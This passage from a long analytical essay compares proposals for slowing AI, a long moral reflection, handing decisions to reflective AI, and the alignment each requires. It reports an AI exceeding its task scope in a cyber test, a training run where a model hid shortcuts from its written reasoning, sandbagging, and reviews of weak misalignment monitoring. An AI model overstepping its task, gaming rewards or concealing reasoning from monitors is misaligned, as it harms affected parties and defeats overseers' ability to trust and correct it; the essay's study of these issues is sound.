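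Kaplan also thinks companies could cheat very easily, by adjusting training so that a model's loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. A limit on the first stage would also encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement-learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

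OpenAI's history supports the first objection. By Mowshowitz's reading of its graph, text prediction barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A cap set slightly beyond GPT-4 could have allowed nearly all the progress of those years, including the first reasoning models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the same effect in reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with equal perplexity, capability rose about half as fast (plausibly 35 to 75 per cent as fast) as at the open-weight frontier. If the leading companies' models behave similarly, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a perfectly enforced cap would at most halve the speed of progress.

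Kaplan would track perplexity along with a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. This would be harder to cheat, but companies would have to agree on several measurements and on what to do when they conflicted. Nobody has yet agreed to a specific number.

### Whether a short delay is a holding arrangement

None of the delays companies have begun is a holding arrangement, because people can't decide what AI should ultimately pursue in a few days, or even in six months. The delays also restrain only those who choose to take part, and a lone company's pause ends when its rivals catch up, whether or not anyone has solved the problem it paused to work on. Pachocki's proposal comes closer because it has an exit condition, but it would last only if every serious competitor accepted the limit.

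Amodei seems to expect more from a slowdown at home. He writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", but Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this without really arguing for it. Lifland thinks reducing the risk that far would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei could be right if alignment needs only a few more months of careful work, but a plan that depends on this leaves very little room for error.

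Short delays are more useful as a way to reach an agreement. A waiting period gives companies practice in holding back a model they want to use. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee that work, and how the company divides its compute. Inspectors would need similar information under a treaty. The AI Futures Project thinks the American government could already require American companies to slow down, before a treaty exists and with little preparation.

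A six-month national pause would probably be too short to settle a treaty as complicated as Plan A, but it could be long enough for the United States and China to agree to keep pausing while they negotiated the rest. If the talks failed, American companies would have used up most of their lead before reaching the point where Alexander thinks they will need it most.

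## A long period of deliberation helped by AI

The long reflection would give people centuries or more to work out what humanity should ultimately aim for, which nobody can do in a six-month pause. Ord set out the idea in *The Precipice* (2020), and MacAskill did so in interviews and in *What We Owe the Future* (2022).

### Safety first, then centuries of thought

Ord's plan for humanity has three stages. People first reach existential security, which he defines as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". An existential risk is a risk of extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's prospects. People then take their time to decide what future they want, and only afterwards start creating it.

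The risk has to stay low because, as *What is existential security* points out, even a small yearly risk makes catastrophe almost certain if it continues long enough. A yearly risk of one in 10,000 would mean about a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe within 10,000 years. To keep that chance below 1 per cent, people would have to cut the yearly risk to about one in a million.

Ord hopes the reflection will end with a final answer about which future is best. In passages that *Reading List Preview* (2022) quotes, he allows that moral questions may have no true answer. In that case, people would look for the answer they would converge on if they reasoned under ideal conditions. If they still disagreed, they would look for the best compromise, which might mean dividing the galaxies between groups with different values.

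Ordinary life would go on during the deliberation. Ord wants people to put off only bold steps that could determine much of the future, such as building superintelligence, spreading through the galaxy or redesigning human biology. They could take such a step early if they became confident that the risk was low.

MacAskill adds some conditions that might help better ideas win. He wants a variety of cultures and fairly free migration, since people's choices about where to live are evidence of which societies are better. He would discourage lying and brainwashing, especially by people in power, and would stop any one culture from becoming strong enough to conquer the rest. These conditions can conflict. MacAskill suggests countries might need population limits, but once a popular country reached its limit, migration would no longer show how many people wanted to live there.

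Estimates of how long the deliberation would take vary widely. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* lists "centuries (or more)" from Ord, thousands or millions of years from Dai, and perhaps a million from MacAskill. In an interview reproduced in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years and compared this to thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career. If humanity lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is the same share of its future as 48 minutes is of an 80,000-hour career.

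### A good position without a destination

Viatopia is MacAskill's idea of a society on course for a near-best future. The long reflection is only one form it could take, so viatopia doesn't require centuries of debate.

In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill starts from the philosopher John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too:

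- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technology
- the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition
- the ability to gain from trade
- very low levels of catastrophic risk

MacAskill also wants society to be able to steer its future. It should keep many different futures possible and help people examine their values. Better arguments should win public debates over time, and decisions should give people as much of what they care about as possible. The structures that make this possible should be hard for anyone to overturn. He calls the list provisional.

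A utopian chooses the final society and builds towards it. The opposite approach is to solve the most urgent problem and then move on to the next. Karl Popper called this piecemeal engineering, and the futurist Kevin Kelly calls it protopianism. Suppose a government could cure several diseases sooner by giving one AI company permanent control of medical research. Someone fixing one problem at a time might well accept the deal, whereas a supporter of viatopia would first ask whether anyone could later take that control away.

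Some of the features MacAskill lists conflict with each other. For example, a structure that nobody can easily overturn rules out futures in which people would have abandoned it. The list also doesn't settle who would stop a reckless company from training a superintelligence. It is more useful as a standard for judging other arrangements than as an arrangement itself.

### What the AI would do

Suppose people were deciding whether to stop killing fish for food. An AI could collect the evidence on whether fish feel pain, make the best case for each answer, and forecast what would happen to fishing towns if the killing stopped. It could look for a deal that fishing countries and their opponents both preferred to a long dispute. It could also decide how much a fish's pain matters. Only that last step would formally take the decision away from people, although an AI that supplied all the evidence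 and arguments would strongly influence their decision.

Ord's version gives AI the smallest role. In the comments on Dai's essay *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord explains that he meant the reflection to come before superintelligence, because people don't have to take the risk of building it. Instead, they would develop many narrower, safer tools; his examples are Wikipedia, theorem provers and the mathematics program Mathematica. Today's general models already do far more than these, so Ord's version would now need a rule about which models people could keep using.

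Ord thinks MacAskill also had in mind a world without superintelligence, but MacAskill's interviews suggest something more advanced. He described a time of "vast intelligence compared to what we have now", perhaps with obedient AIs running the economy. The AIs would do moral philosophy, supplying arguments and perhaps creating new experiences for people to learn from. People would still judge what was right, at least at first, and might very gradually hand over more decisions. He thought it would be reckless to tell the AIs to work out what is right and then do it. His version needs much better alignment than Ord's before the reflection can begin, because the AIs would already be running the economy.

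*For A Deep Reflection* (2026), a post by a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, would have AI do nearly all the intellectual work. It argues that once AI can do such work cheaply, a few years of reflection with its help might achieve more than people could in a thousand years. MacAskill's viatopia essay doesn't give AI a specific role.

Deliberating at an AI's speed would make the waiting much easier to arrange, but some parts of moral learning probably can't happen that fast. An AI might compare every known theory of justice in an afternoon, but it would take decades to learn how children raised under a new kind of government will feel about it at forty. People would also need time to understand the AI's conclusions before they could reasonably accept them.

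The table compares these versions with a more radical one, in which AI makes the decisions itself.

| Version | Main work of the AI | Who decides | Suggested length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's long reflection | Narrow tools for research | People | Ideally thousands of years |
| MacAskill's interviews | Moral arguments and new experiences | People, perhaps giving way gradually to AI | 10,000 to a million years |
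| Deep reflection | Most of the thinking | Left open | Perhaps a few years |
| Handing over to reflective AI | Moral thinking and major decisions | AI | No fixed length |

### Letting AI make the decisions

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. AI could be more virtuous than people, because developers can design it to be good, whereas evolution did not select people for goodness. It could also be far more intelligent, and fast enough to keep up if superintelligence were changing the world very quickly. These AIs should keep examining their values, since today's morality probably contains errors as bad as those of earlier societies.

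The argument depends heavily on how much value a moral mistake could lose. In population ethics, totalism adds up everybody's welfare, while critical-level views count only how far each life is above or below some threshold. If a billion people each have a welfare of 1 and the threshold is 2, the population's value is plus one billion under totalism and minus one billion under the critical-level view. A civilisation that filled galaxies with such people would have created something wonderful if totalism is right, but something terrible if the critical-level view is right.

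Bentham's Bulldog compares three futures, in which people follow the correct values, a compromise between reasonable values, or no particular plan. He guesses that each is worth less than a tenth of the one before, so the unplanned future would be worth less than 1 per cent of the best. He expects the unplanned future if people stay in charge, because they seldom act on moral arguments they find strange. Most wouldn't do much about the suffering of wild animals, for example, even if a superintelligence told them it was very important.

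He would not hand over power to AIs yet. He thinks people should first have strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly scheming. The AIs should also have stable preferences, be willing to revise their values, be far more intelligent than people, and have proved themselves on less important work, such as running a company. Professional philosophers could judge how well they reason about ethics. For a while, people would make the biggest decisions in consultation with AI. If the handover came early, a legal process should let people take power back.

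One objection is that nearly everybody would lose their say in how the world is run. Bentham's Bulldog replies that voters already hand power to representatives, and that most future minds may be digital ones that human governments would ignore. People could keep the solar system while AI decided what to do with the rest of the universe. He also thinks letting people overrule a wiser AI would be like letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

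The chess comparison overlooks that everyone can see who won a game, whereas an AI that has reached a correct but very strange moral conclusion may look exactly like one that has gone wrong. Asking philosophers to test the AI means relying on the human judgement that the plan is supposed to improve on. The power to take back control has a similar problem. Bentham's Bulldog expects the AI's most valuable decisions to be ones that people dislike, and those are the decisions most likely to make people take back control. If they couldn't, the plan would depend entirely on having tested the AI properly beforehand. These problems are a good reason to keep people in charge for now, even for someone who agrees that people are bad at ethics.

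People who want to keep humans in charge could let AI complete tasks, such as driving a car, without letting it govern society. The distinction is less clear for larger tasks. A central bank might ask an AI to set interest rates, and a health service might ask one to decide which treatments to fund. Each could describe this as a task, but after enough such tasks AI would be doing much of the governing. Bentham's Bulldog also expects power to pass to AI gradually, although he thinks some steps, such as giving it control of the legal system, would still require a deliberate choice.

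### Whether the world can wait that long

The economist Robin Hanson attacks the idea in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, a 2021 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He points out that irreversible change is usually the sum of many small choices. Nobody decided to rebuild the world's cities around the car, for example, but undoing that change now would be very expensive. Preventing all such change for centuries would take far more intrusive control than preventing a nuclear war, and Hanson thinks that control would deserve the name "world government". He adds that people might grow so used to the arrangement that it never ended.

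Ord calls Hanson's objection a straw man, since neither he nor MacAskill has proposed banning all new technology. In *The Precipice* he prefers the fewest binding international rules that would keep one or two countries from endangering everyone, partly because he fears that a world government could become totalitarian. This reply answers Hanson if few steps are forbidden. It is less convincing about gradual changes, because a society's values might change greatly if most children grew up with AI companions, without anyone taking a radical step.

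Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. The two therefore differ less about a fifty-year ban on superintelligence than the title of his post suggests, but they differ a great deal about a delay of thousands of years.

In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker (2020) doubts that anyone can nearly eliminate existential risk before the long deliberation begins without making momentous and irreversible decisions. If governments created a permanent global police force to stop terrorists from making engineered viruses, for instance, they would already have settled a large question about how humanity should live.

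This seems right, and Ord now concedes that removing every danger first and reflecting afterwards is a simplification. But some ways of becoming safer are much easier to undo than others. Governments can withdraw inspectors from data centres, but they might never be able to switch off a superintelligence built to keep the peace. Stocker's objection is therefore a good reason to prefer safety measures that people can undo, and it is strongest against plans that require almost perfect safety before reflection starts.

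Another critic worries that a safe and static world would make people worse at thinking. An engineer learns something when a bridge collapses, and a company loses money when it misjudges its customers, but a philosopher with bad ideas may lose nothing. Without growth or outside threats, the ideas that spread might be those that are enjoyable to believe or help people gain status. Groups that could no longer grow richer together would fight over shares and use moral arguments to win. The critic cites Japan, which shut out most of the world for over two centuries and, as far as the critic knows, produced no great advance in that time.

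A commenter on *For A Deep Reflection* argues that long chains of reasoning go wrong unless people check them against the world. If each step is 99 per cent reliable, the chance that a hundred steps are all right is only about 37 per cent.

Ord's version avoids much of this, because companies would still compete and societies could still try different ways of living. Competition is also a poor guide to some moral questions. It helps people find out which bridges stand up, but it did not show slave owners that slavery was wrong, and many of them grew rich. Still, the critic is probably right that people learn to think carefully from work in which failures are visible, and that a society devoted only to philosophy would lose those habits.

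In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai doubts that a lack of time is the problem, because he thinks people have flaws that would survive a long wait, even with AI's help. He says they have no workable moral theory, are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy without realising how bad, care a great deal about status, and are easily misled by flattery and by arguments that merely sound good. He therefore thinks humanity needs a long effort to correct these flaws before it builds superintelligence at all, though that effort could fail. His hope rests on the slow and rather mysterious moral progress people have made so far.

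Ord mostly agreed, and said he would treat the correction as part of the reflection. He is more hopeful than Dai because people made great progress over the past three thousand years, even though very few of them were free to think about such things. But Dai thinks humanity can't be secure until it has largely corrected itself, since overconfident people might end the reflection early. Ord would deal with the urgent dangers first and learn about slower ones along the way.

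One commenter has a less encouraging explanation for the moral progress. A noble in 1526 had far more use for slaves than a rich person has in 2026, so technology may simply have made it easier to behave well. If that is the main reason, delaying technology could also delay moral progress. Another commenter notes that what people learn first affects how they see everything after, so two groups could reflect equally carefully and still reach different conclusions.

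It is also unclear who would take part. Ord compares the long reflection to the Renaissance, in which most people alive at the time played no role. *Reading List Preview* raises the worry that people who enjoy reflecting would dismiss those who disagree as not having thought enough. A public vote at the end would help only if the people who had done the reflecting were willing to accept the result when they lost.

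### Postponing the settlement of space

Settling space is the standard example of something to put off. *The Most Important Thing We'll Ever Do* argues that nobody should trust whoever gets there first to build a good society, because any mistake could spread so widely. Ord has calculated that humanity could wait up to millions of years before losing an appreciable fraction of its future, so waiting would do very little harm by comparison.

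Suppose one group launches a probe that can build copies of itself from the material it finds. If each probe made one copy at every stop, 37 doublings would produce more probes than there are stars in the Milky Way. Crossing the galaxy would take a very long time, but a second probe launched a year later at the same speed would never catch the first. A single launch could therefore end the postponement.

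Today nobody has to enforce the delay, because nobody can build such a probe. Once twenty governments and companies could build one, goodwill would probably not be enough. If each had a one in a thousand chance of launching each year, the chance that none would launch in a century would be about 14 per cent. Over a thousand years it would be about two in a billion. These figures are invented, but if the real ones are anything like them, a delay of centuries would need someone to enforce it.

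Enforcement might not require a world government. Governments could inspect the cargo of every rocket and ban unapproved departures from the solar system, much as they could inspect data centres under a moratorium. This would become harder once people had factories on asteroids. The scheme would also have to stop the inspecting governments from launching secretly, since they would probably have the best rockets.

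A deal could reduce the temptation to grab territory first. MacAskill once suggested dividing the universe equally among ten billion people, about a thousand galaxies each, and letting them trade. But someone would still have to stop those who took more than their share. The division would also settle whether future people and digital minds get anything before the reflection that was supposed to answer such questions.

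A five-year reflection would be much easier to protect. With the same invented figures, the chance of no launch would be about 90 per cent. But AI capable of compressing centuries of philosophy into five years could probably also design the probes, and could itself be the superintelligence that Ord wanted to postpone. The commenter who worries about long chains of reasoning would avoid the delay by reflecting and expanding at the same time. That would bring in more experience, but it would let the first settlers spread their mistakes before anyone noticed them.

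### What the reflection depends on

The long reflection is therefore better understood as something another arrangement has to protect than as an arrangement of its own. It has no way to find a covert project or stop a launch, and Ord's plan assumes that others have already dealt with such dangers. A moratorium or a deal like Plan A could give it some protection for a while, though probably not for thousands of years. Handing power to reflective AIs could protect it for longer, since the AIs could enforce the rules themselves, but people would then have made one of the largest decisions they hoped to postpone.

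People can start deliberating before they achieve complete safety. They can already use AI to examine moral arguments and test possible compromises, and they could do much more of this during even a ten-year moratorium. The moratorium's designers would have to allow for this, for example by protecting open debate and making the emergency powers easy to repeal.

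## How much alignment each arrangement needs

Governments could run a moratorium without trusting any AI, but people who wanted AI's help with moral questions during the moratorium would need honest advice from it. The proposals differ a great deal in how well aligned an AI has to be, and one that needs little at the start may need a lot at the end. Five levels cover most of the range:

1. No new alignment. People rely on inspectors, or on AI they already use.
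2. Reliable behaviour in one domain. A program that reads X-rays keeps to X-rays, and doctors can compare its answers with what they later find in the patient.
3. Honest expert-level work that people cannot fully check. An AI writes a 2,000-page safety analysis, its readers have time to check fifty pages, and the other 1,950 are just as honest.
4. Corrigibility in a system stronger than its overseers. The AI lets people switch it off even though it could stop them.
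5. Full alignment. A superintelligence acts on humanity's values, and nobody has to correct it later.

Each level is harder than the one before, mainly because people can check less. The order is rough, since an AI could in principle write honest reports and still resist a shutdown.

| Arrangement | Needed to start | Needed to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | No new alignment, because inspectors enforce it | Corrigibility or full alignment, if people then build superintelligence |
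| Tools-only world | Reliability in one domain, because each tool does one kind of work; honest work if a Scientist AI guards other systems | Corrigibility or full alignment, if people then build superintelligence |
| Task AI | Corrigibility, because an AI able to stop every rival could also resist its operators | Full alignment, if the next AI is to act on humanity's values by itself |
| Plan A | No new alignment for the deal; honest work by 2035, when AI does much of the alignment research | Full alignment, because superintelligence follows and AIs get the final say on some matters |
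| Short delay | No new alignment for the pause; honest work if the company's newest model does the safety research | Corrigibility, if the next model is stronger than its overseers, but rivals may end the delay before anyone achieves it |
| Ord's long reflection | Reliability in one domain, because people use narrow research tools | Full alignment if people choose superintelligence, and none if they decide against it |
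| Reflection while obedient AIs run the economy | Corrigibility, because people could no longer overpower the AIs | Full alignment, if people hand over the remaining decisions |
| Handing over to reflective AIs | Full alignment, or corrigibility while people can still take power back | Nothing further, because the AIs' decisions are the intended end |

The last two columns differ in how much progress people have to make while they wait. A moratorium leaves almost all the alignment work for later, when researchers would have only existing models and small experiments to work with. Under the task AI plan, researchers must do most of the work before they gain any time, while rival companies are still racing. The plan's supporters accept this because they think any AI powerful enough to stop anyone would also be powerful enough to be dangerous.

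Plan A spreads the work out, but it depends on AI research of which people could check only a sample. If the AIs quietly did poor work, governments could reach 2040 with a safety case that was convincing but wrong.

Corrigibility might be enough for leaving a moratorium, since people could build a superintelligence and keep correcting it. They would then have replaced one holding arrangement with another, which would be close to what Yudkowsky originally wanted.

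### Whether a correctable AI is easier to build

Some researchers dispute the ladder's assumption that corrigibility is easier to achieve than full alignment. In the comments on Arbital's article about task AI, Yudkowsky gives better than even odds that a self-directed AI, or sovereign, would be much harder to build than a task AI, and that its builders would find it much harder to know they had succeeded.

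His reason is that a low-impact AI wouldn't have to predict which side effects people would mind. If its operators told it to build a dam, it could list the large side effects for them to approve, though it would ask a lot of unnecessary questions. A self-directed AI would have to predict which effects people would mind, reliably enough that nobody needed to check.

Yudkowsky also allows that the two might be almost equally hard. Nearly all the difficulty may lie in getting an AI to pursue whatever goal its builders specify, and to keep pursuing it after the AI modifies itself. Adding humanity's values might then make the job only 1 per cent harder.

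The contrary argument starts from what it means to have a goal. Someone who watches a chess program play a thousand games can make a good guess that its goal is to win, because "it tries to win" is a short description and hardly any program chosen at random would win as often. Mathematicians can turn this into a general rule that favours goals which are simple to state and which the agent achieves far better than a random program would. In principle, an AI could apply the same rule to a person to infer their goals, but nobody has such a short rule for identifying "undesirable side effects".

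Yudkowsky objects that an AI could fool the people it learns from. Supporters of the mathematical approach reply that the AI could infer people's goals from the programs their brains were running before it was switched on. Nothing the AI did later could change that evidence, so it would have no reason to tamper with the people. This would remove a serious problem if it worked, but engineers would first have to define which programs a brain is running and which of them count as agents. A person may also have no single goal to find, since a smoker who wants to quit but buys another packet seems to have at least two.

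Some also argue that corrigibility might follow from good values. People want to be able to correct AI, so an AI that had learned their wishes fairly well would let them. But this gives no protection if the AI has misunderstood their wish to be able to correct it.

Another way to limit an AI's impact would be to control what it thinks about. For example, an AI might think only about one small volume of space and build a machine there. Critics point out that because such an AI would ignore everything outside that volume, it could release as much waste heat as a nuclear weapon. Defenders would put the project in Antarctica, keep the AI only slightly more capable than people, and monitor the surroundings. They expect accidental damage to be easier to notice than sabotage, because the AI would not be trying to hide it. This approach would require much less knowledge of human values, but no one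 yet knows how to restrict an AI's thoughts like this.

Christiano, who prefers an AI that mostly predicts its users' orders, questions whether the distinction matters much. He argues that such an AI can cause a catastrophe only if it predicts badly or if an AI that always asked would have caused one too. He thinks most bad predictions would be fairly harmless, because even a crude model of a user wouldn't predict that he would order his own death. Yudkowsky replies that a powerful search for plans might find the rare proposal that would kill the user but that he would approve by mistake.

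Christiano rightly points out that an AI can't follow orders well without understanding people. But whichever design is simpler, a correctable AI has the advantage that its operators can change it if it misunderstands something, whereas a self-directed AI would keep the misunderstanding. The operators do have to be sure that it really accepts correction, and they may learn little about a strong system by testing a weak one.

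An AI given a finite job may still go beyond it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs, about a fifth, the model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. The task had a clear end, as a pivotal act would, but that failure rate would rule out using such a system for a pivotal act and would be too high for many ordinary tools.

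### Fixed values or correctable ones

Some people hope to build an aligned superintelligence first and then hold the long reflection with its help. *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* presents a dilemma for them. If nobody can change the superintelligence's values, its builders must settle the moral questions before building it, so they postpone nothing. If people can change its values, the questions stay open, but whoever controls the AI can answer them for everyone. The first person to get access could use it to take over the world, and giving everybody access would let criminals and terrorists use it.

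The essay concludes that governments should pause before anyone builds superintelligence. A pause would give people more time to work on alignment and on the problems that would remain once it is solved, including misuse, the welfare of AI systems and moral error. The writer concedes that a global pause would be difficult to achieve, and that a design between fixed and correctable might avoid the problems of both, although such a design looks very far off.

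One commenter replies that a correctable superintelligence would not stay correctable for long. An AI that has to check with its owner would lose a conflict with one that doesn't, so the owner would soon have it build a successor with fixed values. On this view, the remaining struggle is over whose values the successor gets, which is a political problem rather than a philosophical one. The essay's writer found the steps reasonable but thought there was almost no chance that good people would win the struggle. Dai warned that an AI far better than people at other things might still be bad at philosophy, so an owner with excellent intentions could still make a terrible moral mistake.

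The commenter assumes that rival superintelligences are already in conflict. A treaty that prevented such a conflict would remove much of the pressure to give up control, but it would not settle who gives the orders.

Several governments could share that control. Suppose, with invented figures, that five governments each hold a key, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wanting to misuse the AI. If every change needs all five keys, and the governments decide independently, the chance of misuse is one in 100,000. But if each also has a 10 per cent chance of refusing a badly needed correction, the chance that the correction is blocked is 41 per cent. The AI's values are then nearly as hard to change as if its builders had fixed them. If any three keys are enough, the chances of misuse and of a blocked correction are both slightly under 1 per cent.

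Real governments don't decide independently, and three of them might agree to shut out the other two. Rivals such as the United States and China are less likely to conspire but more likely to block each other. The AI would also have to obey the procedure rather than the people with the most direct access to the AI. If a coup overthrew one of the five governments, somebody would have to decide who now held its key.

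Builders could also limit how far the AI defers to anyone. They might fix a few rules, such as refusing to help anybody seize power illegally, and leave everything else open to change. This is probably the better of the two ways out of the dilemma because it settles much less in advance than a full set of values, but the same problem remains on a smaller scale. A rule doesn't protect anyone from the operators if they can train the AI to drop it, but if no one can, any mistake in the rule is permanent. The rule against illegal seizures of power could go wrong after a disputed election, for example, when the AI might have to judge who the lawful government was. Making rules expire after ten years unless a large majority renewed them would limit the damage from a mistake, but someone planning to seize power could wait for the expiry date.

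The dilemma is less severe for top-expert-level AI. Under Plan A, many companies would have systems of similar strength, so no single owner could easily impose its values on the rest. This is a reason to do as much of the deliberating as possible before superintelligence arrives.

### Evidence from current systems

The later stages of Plan A depend on AI models working honestly when people cannot fully check their work. Developers can't yet show that their models will do this, even where the models seem to behave well.

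Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, partly because they probably lack strong hidden abilities and because severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice. Anthropic also considers diffuse sandbagging, in which an AI deliberately does slightly worse work across many tasks, and thinks its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from it. Of all failures, this one would do the most harm to a plan that relies on AI for alignment research, because no single piece of work would look suspicious.

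METR published an outside assessment of this case in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

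Safety that comes from limited capability declines as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Better tests would help, but Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those tests. The same doubt applies to moral advice, because an AI that gives examiners wise answers may have good judgement or may only have learned what examiners like.

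People can also check a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, but Google found by accident that this check can easily fail. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a high score without doing the task properly) also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report. The run was small and not part of any production model. Words about cheating became 61 per cent rarer in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

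If those signs track the true number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model did not mention in its reasoning roughly quadrupled, from 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed about constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

The result is a warning about a training mistake and does not measure how often Google's products cheat. Google cites it to explain why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so. But the same mistake would be easy to make with an AI that advises on values. If trainers penalised reasoning they found morally offensive, the AI might reach the same conclusions but stop writing down why. People reading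 its stated reasons would then be judging an argument that had not produced the advice.

Models may also be able to control what they write without anyone realising. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control its written reasoning better than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the test for it did not exist yet.

### Whether people could rely on AI's advice about values

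An honest adviser can still be wrong, and people may find it hard to resist one that argues better than they do. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when these experts chose their issues, researched them in advance and could win £1,000. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts the AI's advantage on policy questions at about 5 points.

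The AI's advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI limited to human response speed and message length. Anyone organising a debate about values could easily impose the same limits. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which offers people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. An AI that offered hundreds of honest reasons in an afternoon would count as persuading, but nobody could inspect more than a few of them. Slowing the AI down would give people time to look for mistakes, although they would still have to judge which arguments were correct.

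True arguments aren't necessarily more persuasive than false ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for it or against it. The AI could substantially raise or lower belief, and people rated the AI that promoted the conspiracy as more informative. Telling it to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief. These results are encouraging for factual questions, such as whether fish feel pain. They help less with moral questions, such as how much that pain matters, because there is no agreed list of moral facts to check an answer against.

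Covert influence looks much weaker than open argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. Tadepalli likewise argues that there is no evidence of large-scale AI persuasion outside experiments.

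In a long reflection, by contrast, people would ask AI to argue with them about what matters, which is the kind of conversation that moved opinion by 21 points. The one-point result is a good reason not to worry much about a slight bias in a chatbot that people use for recipes and emails. But it covers one policy over eight weeks, so it is weak evidence about the effects of decades of moral advice that people have asked for.

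A commenter on the pausing essay describes the strictest response, which comes from Vladimir Nesov, a writer on alignment. In his view, a person's choice of values would be legitimate only if it did not depend on anything that only a superintelligence could have supplied. Even a list of options would be suspect unless the person might have met the same list in a world without superintelligence. AI could perhaps still check facts under this rule, but people would have to come up with the moral ideas themselves and would lose much of the help that MacAskill hopes for.

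A milder precaution would be to put each question to AIs from several rival companies, without letting them see one another's answers, and to be suspicious of any conclusion that only one of them supports. People would also have to compare what an AI tells different users, since it might give its company's owner different moral advice from everyone else. These checks could expose one company's bias, but they would miss a mistake that all the AIs shared because they had learned from much the same writing.

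## How long an agreement can hold

Decades of moral debate or alignment research are possible only if the agreement that protects them lasts as long. Three things weaken an agreement over time. The number of chips grows, so a country that decides to cheat has more computing power to use each year. Methods improve, so each chip can do more. A country can also gain by cheating while the others comply, and the temptation grows as cheating gets faster.

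### How a fixed cap loses its force

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues caps training at 10^24 FLOP. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of r each year, then after t years a run at the cap can achieve what would have taken r^t times as much compute at the start. Scher and colleagues assume that r is 3. An older estimate is that the compute needed halves every eight months, which makes r about 2.8. The table shows how many times more effective a run at the cap becomes.

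| How fast methods improve | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | 27 | 243 | 59,000 |
| Compute needed halves every eight months | 23 | 181 | 33,000 |
| A tenth of the eight-month rate | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

The first two rates are close, but after ten years one result is nearly twice the other, so the large numbers are only a rough guide. The last row shows that the cap would still restrict developers after ten years if the treaty's ban on research cut progress to a tenth of its old rate, but would hardly restrict them without the ban.

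Governments could lower the cap every year to keep up. At threefold progress, they would have to cut it to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP after five years. But the draft lets anyone keep 16 H100s outside monitored sites, and those could perform that many operations in about three days. After ten years, a single H100 could do the equivalent of today's capped run in under five hours. Inspectors would then have to find individual chips, which is close to impossible.

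These figures probably overstate the problem, because many algorithmic improvements help only in very large training runs. One commenter on Plan A estimates that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is roughly right, developers limited to 10^24 FLOP would gain much less from new methods than the leading companies do today.
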